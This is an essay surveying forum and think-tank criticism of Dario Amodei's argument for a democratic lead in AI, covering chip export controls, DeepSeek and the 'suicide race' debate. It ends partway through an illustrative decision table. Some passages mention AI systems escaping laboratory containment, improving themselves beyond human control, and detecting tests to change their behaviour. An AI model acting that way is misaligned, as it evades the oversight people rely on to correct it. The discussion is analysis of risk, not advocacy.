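# Rationalist Criticism of Dario Amodei's Case for a Democratic Lead in AI

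## What did Amodei propose, and who answered him?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, which he left to start Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Since October 2024 he has argued that democracies need to reach powerful AI before authoritarian states, especially China, and that they should do so by building quickly and keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands.

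Some of the sharpest critics of this advice share Amodei's belief that AI could go catastrophically wrong. Many of them write on LessWrong, a forum that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI risk and whose regulars often call themselves rationalists. Others write on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which serves a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money. They mainly worry that a race for the lead could end with nobody in control of the result. Amodei's defenders, some of whom post on the same sites, reply that the race is happening anyway and that it matters who is ahead.

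"Powerful AI" is Amodei's term for AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. Most forum writers instead say artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually sets a lower bar, requiring AI to be at least as capable as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The difference seldom matters in the dispute over who should build it first. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei described a model that can carry out a job lasting hours, days or weeks alone, asking for clarification when needed, as a good employee would. The computers that trained the model could then run millions of copies of it. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

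Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run such systems, and scaling means using more compute to build more capable models. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A modern model's goals come from training, which rewards some outputs over others, rather than from explicit instructions in code, so developers have to infer from the model's behavior what it has learned to aim at. If they infer wrongly about a system more capable than they are, the result could be a loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop the system.

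### The entente strategy

Most of *Machines of Loving Grace* is about biology, mental health, poverty and the meaning of work. Its best-known prediction is that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. The section on peace and governance is gloomier. Amodei expects AI to improve health fairly directly, but he sees no strong reason to think it will advance democracy or peace, because it can help both sides of a conflict. If anything, he thinks autocrats may gain more, since AI seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore argues that anyone who wants AI to favor individual rights will have to fight for that outcome, and that democracies need to be strong enough to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

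Amodei's best guess at how to achieve a democratic lead in AI is an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would first secure its AI supply chain, then scale quickly while "blocking or delaying adversaries' access to key resources like chips and semiconductor equipment". He thinks this should give the coalition a clear advantage in powerful AI, though it may be only temporary.

The coalition then uses its advantage to build "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share of the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition offers to more and more countries if they support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the Eisenhower-era program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries join, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated and eventually do better by taking the same deal,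 in which they stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

At its most optimistic, the plan ends in what Amodei calls an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, leaving the United States without a serious rival, and Francis Fukuyama was then arguing that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. Those conditions did not last, but Amodei hopes that this time they could. For that to happen, a technical lead that may be temporary has to produce a more or less permanent political settlement, and it can do so only if other governments, including hostile ones, accept the offer before the lead runs out.

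Within days, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, called the whole plan a suicide race, although the passage never uses the word "race". In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he wrote that "scaling quickly" is "nerd-code" for racing to build AGI. Amodei later developed the part about chips in a January 2025 essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The name "entente" came from RAND, a nonprofit American research organization with long ties to the defense establishment. A footnote in Amodei's essay gives it as the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that lays out roughly the same strategy. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title in the two years since, though it may have released a version under another name or kept it private.

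RAND did publish *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), which is more noncommittal. It sets out eight scenarios, which Pavel and colleagues tested in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. Two of the scenarios resemble Amodei's picture. In one, a multilateral coalition of democracies leads, and in the other, "The New '90s", centralized development of AGI empowers the United States. In others, AGI empowers China, AGI disempowers both the United States and its adversaries, or development stops. Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for the size of their effects and do not claim that any of them is probable.

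Later that year, Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, still offered six archetypal strategies for the country to learn from. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would have the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course that takes. They say explicitly that their strategy is not for winning the race or slowing it. Tegmark attributed the entente to both Amodei and RAND, but given the published record, it is better to treat it as Amodei's.

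### The first reactions

On LessWrong, much of the discussion under the link to Amodei's essay was about its omission of AI's risks. Amodei says at the start that he thinks and talks a lot about the risks, and that here he wants to sketch a world in which everything goes right. One commenter found this hard to reconcile with the rest of Anthropic's public writing. The commenter reported that neither "extinction" nor "disempowerment" appeared anywhere on the company's website or Amodei's own, and that "existential" and "existentially" appeared three times in total. Anthropic wrote instead about "catastrophic" risk, which most readers would take to include far smaller disasters, down to damages of perhaps $100 million. OpenAI, by contrast, mentioned extinction in the second paragraph of its page on superalignment, its program for controlling AI much smarter than people. Yet Amodei had now written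 at length about what AI could do for health, poverty and peace. The commenter thought that Anthropic, which sells AI products, was sharing a heavily filtered version of what its leaders believed.

Others pointed out that Amodei's written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023 had treated existential risk as a serious possibility. He had also signed that year's one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. So he had hardly hidden his view, but the complaint was about proportion, and the commenter had asked for an explanation of the pattern across everything Anthropic had published. That complaint was fair, because a Senate filing and a signature count for much less than a long essay for the general public.

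An Anthropic employee defended the essay in the same thread, saying that nothing they had seen inside the company conflicted with it and that it was meant for people who had not yet thought much about a radical future. Amodei did publish the companion piece, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), fifteen months after the essay on the benefits. He writes there that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power that is coming.

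A second complaint in the thread has more bearing on the entente. Amodei seems to imagine five to ten years in which AI systems are very fast, very numerous and somewhat smarter than the best humans, but do not become much smarter than that. One commenter saw no argument for why progress would stop there. If Amodei expected people to deliberately slow it, the commenter added, he should say so, because that would take unprecedented international coordination over a technology with obvious military uses. Perhaps a US-backed entente could impose a slowdown on everyone else, but that too would be an enormous undertaking.

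The Anthropic employee granted that the essay should have been clearer about any deliberate slowdown it assumed. The employee also agreed that countries were unlikely to slow down together before one actor or coalition had a lead large enough to enforce a slowdown alone, but thought such a lead reasonably likely to come in time. In Amodei's passage, the entente uses its lead to win over or deter rivals. The employee's version adds a purpose the passage does not mention, since the lead would also let the entente slow everyone down.

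In *AI #86* (2024), part of his weekly survey of AI news, Zvi Mowshowitz liked the essay a lot but thought it assumed away the hard part, which is aligning AI. He titled one section "Assuming the Can Opener", after the joke about an economist stranded with canned food who plans to eat by assuming a can opener. He did not mind the assumption in the parts on medicine, since a thought experiment can assume anything as long as everyone remembers what was assumed. He found it strangest in the part on governance, where Amodei supposes that humans have kept control of AI and then asks whether democrats or autocrats will prevail. Mowshowitz thought the answer depends heavily on how humans kept control. For example, a method of control that only one company or government had would lead to very different politics from one that everybody could use.

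Mowshowitz also had a more practical objection to the entente, about how its targets would respond once they learned of the plan. He quoted the researcher Haydn Belfield, who pointed out that instead of giving up, other states could try to reach an agreement or threaten to escalate with sanctions, cyberattacks or blockades. In his passage, Amodei describes them eventually accepting the bargain but doesn't discuss what they would do in the meantime.

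The reactions Mowshowitz collected show how much people who take AI risk seriously already disagreed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the essay to planning light shows with nuclear explosions when nobody has any idea how to shape one. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, welcomed it, because he thought the people building AI needed a picture of the future they were working toward. Critch was 97 percent confident that the problem of controlling AI is tractable, but put the chance that nobody solves it at 25 percent. Mowshowitz found the first figure absurd and noted that Anthropic says it does not know how hard alignment will be. Even by the estimate of Critch, an admirer of the essay, there is one chance in four that the coalition wins its lead in a technology nobody knows how to control.

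### Tegmark's two camps

A year later, in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) labelled the two sides of this disagreement Camp A, which would "race to superintelligence safely", and Camp B, which would not race. (Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability.) As he describes them, people in Camp A believe superintelligence is inevitable because of market forces, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country had better build it first. People in Camp B believe racing is bad because it leads to uncontrollable AI, tyranny or extinction. He also thinks Camp A is content with voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft.

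Tegmark told the two camps apart by who signed two public statements. People from both camps had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A new statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Tegmark says he personally invited the head of every leading US AI company to sign, and none did. By this test Amodei belongs in Camp A. The entente passage fits the description reasonably well, since it presents a coalition of democracies as the group that should get there first.

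Some readers welcomed the division. One argued that people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it carefully had passed as allies for too long, despite having very different goals. A user who reposted the piece on the EA Forum concluded "with dismay" that most of effective altruism, or at least most of its money and influence, was in Camp A, and for that reason no longer identified with the movement.

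Many others would not place themselves in either camp. One commenter was annoyed that Tegmark did not seem to understand the fairly common position of pushing hard for global coordination, preparing in case it fails, and not asking a relatively responsible developer to stop on its own. Another thought both camps were right, because nobody is ready to race and the race is extremely hard to stop. A commenter from OpenAI who favored thoughtful regulation would not sign the 2025 statement, arguing that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a ban would push the work into secrecy. In a separate LessWrong post, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, another user called the two-camp framing counterproductive and offered a different one.

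People disagree partly because they differ on which disaster they fear more. A commenter under *The Hopium Wars* put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that he put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75 percent. A race could seem worth its dangers to someone who held those estimates, but not to someone who reversed them.

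The two-camp scheme also hides the fact that the entente combines separable measures. A person can support denying chips to China, which slows a rival down, and oppose scaling quickly, which speeds up the democracies. Some writers on the EA Forum take roughly this position. They hold that export controls, the US rules restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, are compatible with seeking shared governance of AI with Beijing. In their view, heavy-handed talk of a contest endangers that effort because it could push China to develop AI on its own and with less care.

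## How does Amodei argue that chips decide who leads?

Chips took up only one clause of the entente passage, but three months later they were Amodei's main subject. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), an op-ed he wrote with Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, ran in the Wall Street Journal on January 6, 2025. It urged the incoming administration to combine faster development with strong export controls. They thought the leading labs would probably have powerful AI by 2027. They also thought China would struggle to make the chips for it, because Huawei's Ascend chips, the best Chinese ones, were well behind those of the American company Nvidia, and Huawei might not be able to make enough of them even for China.

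Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it said had cost only $6 million to train. If a good model cost so little, perhaps chips mattered less than Amodei thought, or perhaps the controls had already failed. He replied within days in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), which says that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. His argument goes roughly like this:

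1. Training a model with more compute makes it better, and does so fairly predictably.
2. Training keeps getting more efficient, but companies spend the savings on smarter models, so the cost of the leading models keeps rising.
3. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will therefore need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
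4. Several American companies will have that many chips. China's own chips won't be competitive in time, and only well-enforced export controls can keep it from getting millions of foreign ones.
5. Export controls are therefore the most important factor in whether China has powerful AI when the United States does.

In the second step, Amodei argues that DeepSeek's efficiency strengthens the case for the controls. He imagines a model that costs $10 million to train and solves 40 percent of some set of coding tasks, and another that costs $100 million and solves 60 percent. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company could get the 40 percent model for $5 million or the 60 percent model for $50 million. He expects companies to choose the smarter model and then keep spending, because a smarter model is worth so much more. If he is right, an efficiency gain makes every chip more valuable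 to whoever has it and gives the United States more reason to withhold chips from China.

### The arithmetic of DeepSeek

Amodei also denied that V3 was unusually cheap. He compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. V3 was also worse than Sonnet, by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, which should halve the cost again. He multiplied the fourfold and twofold reductions and concluded that it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost an eighth as much as American models from a year before.

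The factor of eight is a bit generous. Amodei also says that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and a fourfold annual fall over that period is a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2. Doubling that for the difference in quality gives 4.5 to 6.3. If Sonnet cost $30 million, a model like V3 should have cost around $5 million to $7 million, and DeepSeek said $6 million. So his conclusion holds if the fourfold rate is about right. His team's estimate in 2020 was 1.68 times a year. He had reasons to think progress had sped up since, but at the old rate the same calculation gives about $10 million, and DeepSeek would have looked well ahead of the trend.

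A Chinese AI engineer accepted much of this analysis but drew the opposite conclusion. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, the engineer argued that any team with enough money and engineering skill could have reached DeepSeek's level in 2024 or 2025 by following the same curve, which made the spread of AI a matter of economics. Amodei would answer that money stops being enough once a team cannot buy the chips. He thought R1 had been easy to copy only because training models to reason was new, and spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought large gains. Companies were already raising that spending toward hundreds of millions and then billions. He called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could produce good reasoning models, and predicted that it would soon pass.

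That prediction has held up badly. In February 2025, Amodei counted three to five companies in the United States and one in China that could build models at or near the frontier. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counted dozens of strong Chinese developers by late 2026, compared with three American leaders.

The chips themselves are a separate question from the cost of one model. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth roughly $1 billion, which he put within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. The $6 million covered a single training run, and DeepSeek's total spending was not very different from that of its American rivals. He thought the 50,000 were a mix of three models:

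- H100s, which the controls had always banned, so DeepSeek must have got any it had through smugglers or front companies.
- H800s, which Nvidia designed to fit under the first limits in 2022 and which Washington banned in October 2023.
- H20s, which were still legal. They are poor for training but good for inference, the work of running a finished model, and Amodei wanted them banned too.

Amodei took DeepSeek's mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since otherwise the company would have bought only H100s. He also argued that smuggling could not grow much further, because a billion dollars of trade can be hidden but $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder still. His figures imply a price of $20,000 a chip, so $10 billion would buy half a million chips and $100 billion would buy five million. The controls could therefore let through tens of thousands of chips and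 still keep China from getting the millions that he thought powerful AI would need.

### One country with powerful AI, or two

If China gets millions of chips, Amodei expects a "bipolar world", in which both the United States and China have powerful AI. He doesn't think this would be stable. Even with equal AI, he says, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and with its large industrial base it might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China doesn't get the chips, he expects an at least temporarily "unipolar world", in which only the United States and its allies have these models and might take a long-lasting lead.

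The argument gives China's factories a lot of weight in one half and hardly any in the other. If industrial strength could make China dominant when its AI is equal, it might also make up for AI that is slightly worse. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raised a similar objection to Amodei's later writing. He agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but asked how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances drop out of the discussion once the subject is AI. Amodei does not explain this in the 2025 essay. A lead in AI would have to be large or lasting to outweigh everything else.

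Amodei makes his case for a lasting lead in one sentence, saying it is unclear whether the unipolar world would last, but that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". On LessWrong, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, interpreted this as a call for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. People who worry about losing control of AI tend to fear this process most, because humans may understand less of each new generation.

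"Call" is too strong a word for Amodei's sentence. He writes that there is "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage, and he doesn't ask anyone to bring it about in this way. He also writes that AI systems can "help" to make better ones, which is less than full recursive self-improvement. His company, Anthropic, later defined that term in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

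Still, Miotti's criticism has some basis. Amodei recommends the policy most likely to produce a unipolar world, and the only way he gives to make that world last is AI that improves AI. He doesn't mention in the essay that this might be dangerous, although he had been warning about AI risk for years. A reader who knew only this essay could reasonably conclude that he considered the process desirable.

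In a footnote to the same sentence, Amodei writes that the goal is to stop China and other authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny China "the immense benefits in science, medicine, quality of life", which he says everyone should have. In a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider (2025) for the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, he explained how this might work. American companies would keep the models on their own computers and rent out access. Chinese users could ask for help with cancer drugs or energy production, but the companies would block questions about hydrogen bombs or finding nuclear submarines.

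Renting models to China would share many of the benefits, but on terms China might not like. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei said he worried less about Chinese firms renting American chips than owning them, because the United States could cut off rented access instantly. It could cut off rented models too, so China would get new medicines only as long as the US government and a few American companies allowed it.

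### How long a lead, and could China steal it?

In the interview with Schneider, Amodei also said that the largest gap he could imagine between the United States and China was about two years, a figure that is not in the essay. He said this was the gap to aim for, and described two ways to stay ahead, accelerating and holding back the other side. Accelerating leaves less time to be careful. Export controls widen the gap without this drawback, and the United States could use the extra lead time to work more carefully. With a two-year lead, it might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. He called this his best guess and said it might be futile.

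He preferred controls partly because he expected little from diplomacy. One law can bind all American companies, he said, but nothing comparable binds the United States and China. He thought treaties or shared goals might make things 10 percent safer, which was worth having. He believed that only very strong evidence of danger would get two rival powers to pause, and he told people who want a pause that they should first produce that evidence.

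Amodei also described another way for a temporary lead to produce something lasting. He said that because the lead would run out within two years, the world would eventually need some form of international governance of AI, and the United States would do better to negotiate it from strength. He said the plan was not to "crush our adversaries", which he doubted would even work. This argument is much closer to the entente than to the sentence that alarmed Miotti, because the lasting result is a political settlement that doesn't depend on AI systems building their successors. Amodei seems to have held both ideas at once, and he has never really said which he is relying on.

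Both depend on China not having the model. One commenter on a LessWrong link to the DeepSeek essay thought this step failed. The commenter wrote that if AI smarter than almost all humans appeared in 2026 or 2027, China and several other countries would by default be able to steal the first such models almost immediately. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a country that can copy the file doesn't need the chips that trained it. Someone replied that China probably still wouldn't have enough inference compute to compete.

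Schneider reminded Amodei that he had once said a state would succeed in stealing a model's weights if it made that its top priority. Amodei now called keeping them safe for two years "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from AI models that are good at security. He described Anthropic's security level at the time as relatively ordinary for a technology company. The next level was meant to stop capable thieves who don't work for a government, and protection against states began one level above that. He also said that running a stolen model would not be very difficult, but that using it to develop the next one would be much harder, because its makers had built it around their own computers.

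The reply about inference compute is strong when the number of copies matters. A country that can run a seventh as many geniuses will get less science and less economic growth. The reply is weaker for tasks where one good answer is enough, such as designing a weapon or breaking into a computer system. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that the makers of Firefox had fixed more security bugs in a month using its Claude Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. A thief would not need a whole datacenter to use such a model against other people's software. Chinese chips have also improved most at inference, where they perform better than at training, and this further weakens the reply.

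### What Anthropic said in 2026

By then Anthropic had turned Amodei's essay into company policy. Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026) describes two versions of 2028, the year by which the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In the first, American policymakers have tightened the controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the lead growing. In the second, policymakers have not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The company now hopes for a lead of up to two years, which was the maximum Amodei gave in the interview.

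The paper is more careful than the 2025 essay about what it means to lead. It warns that calling the competition a race can give a false impression of a finish line, and it says that better models alone are not enough. If China put slightly worse AI to use faster across its economy and security services, it could gain advantages that outweigh the difference. This partly answers Bauschard. But the paper is less cautious than the essay about AI that improves AI. It says that more compute lets a lab run more experiments and so find more efficient methods, and that this loop will tighten as models do more of the research. It concludes that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead". The 2025 essay had treated this as a possibility, while the paper expects it to happen. Miotti's reading therefore fits the paper better than it fits the essay he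 was discussing.

Anthropic also had to explain why the Chinese labs were still so close, since by its own account American models were only "at least several months" ahead. It blamed two workarounds, one of which was access to American chips through smuggling and data centers abroad. Federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which was legal because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to extend the law to remote use, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

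The other workaround was distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. In the 2025 essay, Amodei took no position on reports of distillation and accepted DeepSeek's account of how it trained its models. That was fair to DeepSeek, but it left his argument incomplete, because if a lab can copy much of what a frontier model has learned, denying it chips may not keep it far behind.

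Anthropic has an obvious interest in this explanation, since it sells the answers and wants the government's help in protecting them. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut, and an article in Chinese state-owned media that called it a "back door" that the country's labs depend on. Neither source can show how much of the gap distillation closed. The paper also credits Chinese labs with world-class talent and notes that distillation itself needs a certain amount of compute.

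### The forecasts, two years on

Amodei's forecast of AI smarter than almost all humans runs to the end of 2027, so it can't be judged yet. His forecast about Chinese hardware has held up well. In the interview, he said Huawei would take 10 to 15 years to catch up, but called that almost irrelevant because the critical period would be over by 2030 at the latest. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a later analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number, and that its newest chip does about a seventh as much work as Nvidia's B300. Together, these differences leave Huawei with roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's computing power. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

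Satellite images also show the difference. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used them to count the cooling units on a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia and estimate how much power its computers could draw. Combining this with Huawei's chip sales, they put the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the work of one Nvidia H100. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, and it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of the range would be only an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 by early 2028. Amodei had written that DeepSeek had two to three times fewer chips than the first Colossus,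 and that export controls would greatly widen the gap in the next generation of clusters. He was comparing a company's whole stock of chips with one site, not one site with another, but the gap between the largest clusters does seem to have grown about as he said.

His premise about "millions of chips" has held up less well. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million Ascend chips by the end of March 2026, according to sales estimates used by Cottier and Bye, so by simple count China already had more than a million chips without smuggling any. Those chips are weaker than Nvidia's, but Chinese companies also rent computing abroad. In 2026 they had remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s, and they could have access to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post. At $20,000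 each, 2.8 million H100s would cost $56 billion. Amodei had thought that nobody could hide a trade of that size, but companies that rent the computing don't need to hide it.

DeepSeek has been moving to Huawei chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chips were doing well at inference but struggling with training, which is far more complex. In December, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. Those chips were already handling a large share, or at least a large volume, of live traffic. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) predicts that DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. It also says that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs,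 which is what Amodei would have predicted.

The gap between the models themselves is harder to pin down, because test scores and time give different pictures. Bloomberg Intelligence, which compares test scores, put the American lead at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. China Daily is state media, but its number continues the trend. Measured in time, the gap has barely changed. Dan Wang (2026), in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months in November, compared with the seven to ten months that Amodei gave for V3 nearly two years earlier. Scores can converge while the lag stays the same if both sides are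 nearing the top of a test, so I would not read the percentages as a sign that China is about to catch up.

 

Wang also says the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine. If chips decided who leads as directly as Amodei's essay implies, an advantage of that size should have produced a lead of more than six to nine months. It may still do so if AI takes over more of the research and compute starts to compound as Anthropic expects. For now, a powerful model built in America would give the United States a unipolar world for less than a year, well short of the two years Amodei was aiming for.

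Anthropic says the Chinese labs stayed close through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, and that explanation is now being tested. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, reports that Washington and the American labs moved to block all three in November 2026, and describes the American lead growing to nine months, from between three and six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. If the three channels close and the lead still doesn't grow much beyond nine months in 2027, Chinese engineering will have mattered more, and chips less, than Amodei and his company have argued.

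## Is the race one that both sides lose?

A lead in AI helps the United States only if it can control the AI it builds. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark argues that it won't be able to, and that China won't either. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to align or control it.
2. If the United States and its allies race to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too.
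3. Both sides will then cut corners on safety to try to win.
4. Whoever finishes first will lose control of its AGI, which is a disaster for both sides.

Tegmark calls this a suicide race. In an arms race, he writes, the winner ends up better off than the loser, whereas a suicide race is a disaster for both sides if either finishes. A country that builds better missiles than its rival has weapons it can use, but an AGI that nobody controls is as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else.

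Most of Tegmark's evidence is for the first step. Ten years earlier, most AI researchers had thought that something like GPT-4 was decades away, and alignment had turned out to be harder than many of them expected. His argument depends only on AGI arriving before a way to control it, not on the exact date. He said that companies mostly trained models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things, and compared this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to be a language model combined with memory, databases and other tools, and thought that research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan.

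This argument depends mostly on its first step. If nobody can control AGI, a careful developer with no rivals would lose control of it too, so it hardly matters whether China races or who cuts corners. If a careful developer could control it, the second and third steps matter a great deal, because the race itself might cause the disaster. But then the race might also end well for somebody, so "suicide" is too strong a word.

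*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a race could cause a disaster that more careful developers would avoid. AGI is quicker and easier to build without safety work, so whoever skips that work may finish first. A race also leaves less time for alignment research, draws people and money away from it, and makes it harder for the United States and China to work on it together.

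### Could anyone control AGI?

Several commenters under Tegmark's post doubted the first step. One, who works on alignment full-time, thought Amodei may well be right that developers can align AI smarter than humans. The commenter's plan was for AI agents built around language models. Before taking any action with major consequences, the agent would have to predict the results and compare them with its instructions and a written set of ethical principles. Developers would keep reminding the model that it is a helpful, cautious assistant. They would also train it to follow instructions while it was still less capable than people, so that they could correct their mistakes.

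The commenter expected most companies to do something like this anyway, because it is cheap and fairly obvious, and concluded that the race was "not clearly a suicide race". But the commenter didn't think a promising plan justified racing, and thought a sane world would ban the launch of any real AGI until people had carefully analyzed such methods and tested them in closed environments.

Another commenter, Noosphere89, suggested training models on large synthetic datasets about human values before they are capable enough to fool their trainers. Tegmark replied that this plan had no proofs or even numerical limits on the risk, and that we demand such limits for much less dangerous technology. His post gives the example of nuclear reactors, whose meltdown risk must be below 0.0001 percent a year. Noosphere89 answered that nobody can prove things about everything an AGI might do, and that several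 imperfect safeguards together might be enough.

Tegmark's standard is reasonable for deciding whether to launch an AGI, but it isn't enough to support his fourth step. If developers can't guarantee control, the race is reckless, but the winner won't necessarily lose control, just as an uncertified aircraft won't necessarily crash.

Expert opinion supports "reckless" better than "suicidal". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of permanently losing control. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. These figures are alarming but far from certainty. On the EA Forum, the user who reposted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* had still not seen a good argument that the risk is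 low. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show that the risk is close to 100 percent.

Another reply to Tegmark doesn't depend on AGI being safe. One commenter described people who expect to build AGI inside a secure laboratory and study it there before deciding whether to use it. They would want to know exactly how dangerous it was before rivals they didn't trust had it too, so that they could decide what treaties to seek and where to draw red lines. The more dangerous they believed AGI to be, the more they would spend on getting it first. The commenter thought the only way to discourage them would be to convince them that it would escape from the laboratory.

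This explains well why warnings can backfire, but it isn't a good argument for racing. The commenter who made it expected AI systems to soon start improving themselves without human help, and perhaps later to become able to escape, and thought security was improving too slowly. Laboratory findings may also mislead people. As Rendall and colleagues point out, the best current models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behavior as a result.

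### What if China races anyway?

Even someone who thinks AI will probably take over might want to race if China will build AGI regardless. One commenter argued that the best American strategy depends on how likely a takeover is, how bad a Chinese win would be, and how likely China is to hold back if the United States does. The commenter thought Tegmark's post had made no progress on the first or third question.

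A small calculation shows how these questions fit together. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that an AI takeover is worth 0 to the United States, and that winning the race and keeping control is worth 1. Then let:

- p be the chance of an AI takeover if anyone races
- w be the chance that the United States wins if both countries race
- v be the value to the United States of a world where China wins and keeps control
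- q be the chance that China races even if the United States holds back
- c be the value to the United States of both countries holding back

Racing is worth (1 − p)(w + (1 − w)v), since the United States benefits only if AI doesn't take over, in which case it either wins or lives with a Chinese win. Holding back is worth q(1 − p)v + (1 − q)c.

If p is 50 percent, w is 80 percent, v is 0.2 and c is 0.9, racing is worth 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 0.42. Holding back is worth 0.1 if China races anyway and 0.9 if it doesn't. Racing is therefore better only if the chance that China would race anyway is above 60 percent. The table keeps w and c the same and varies p and v.

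| Takeover risk (p) | Value of a Chinese win (v) | Value of racing | Racing is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.80 | 14% |
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.63 | 36% |
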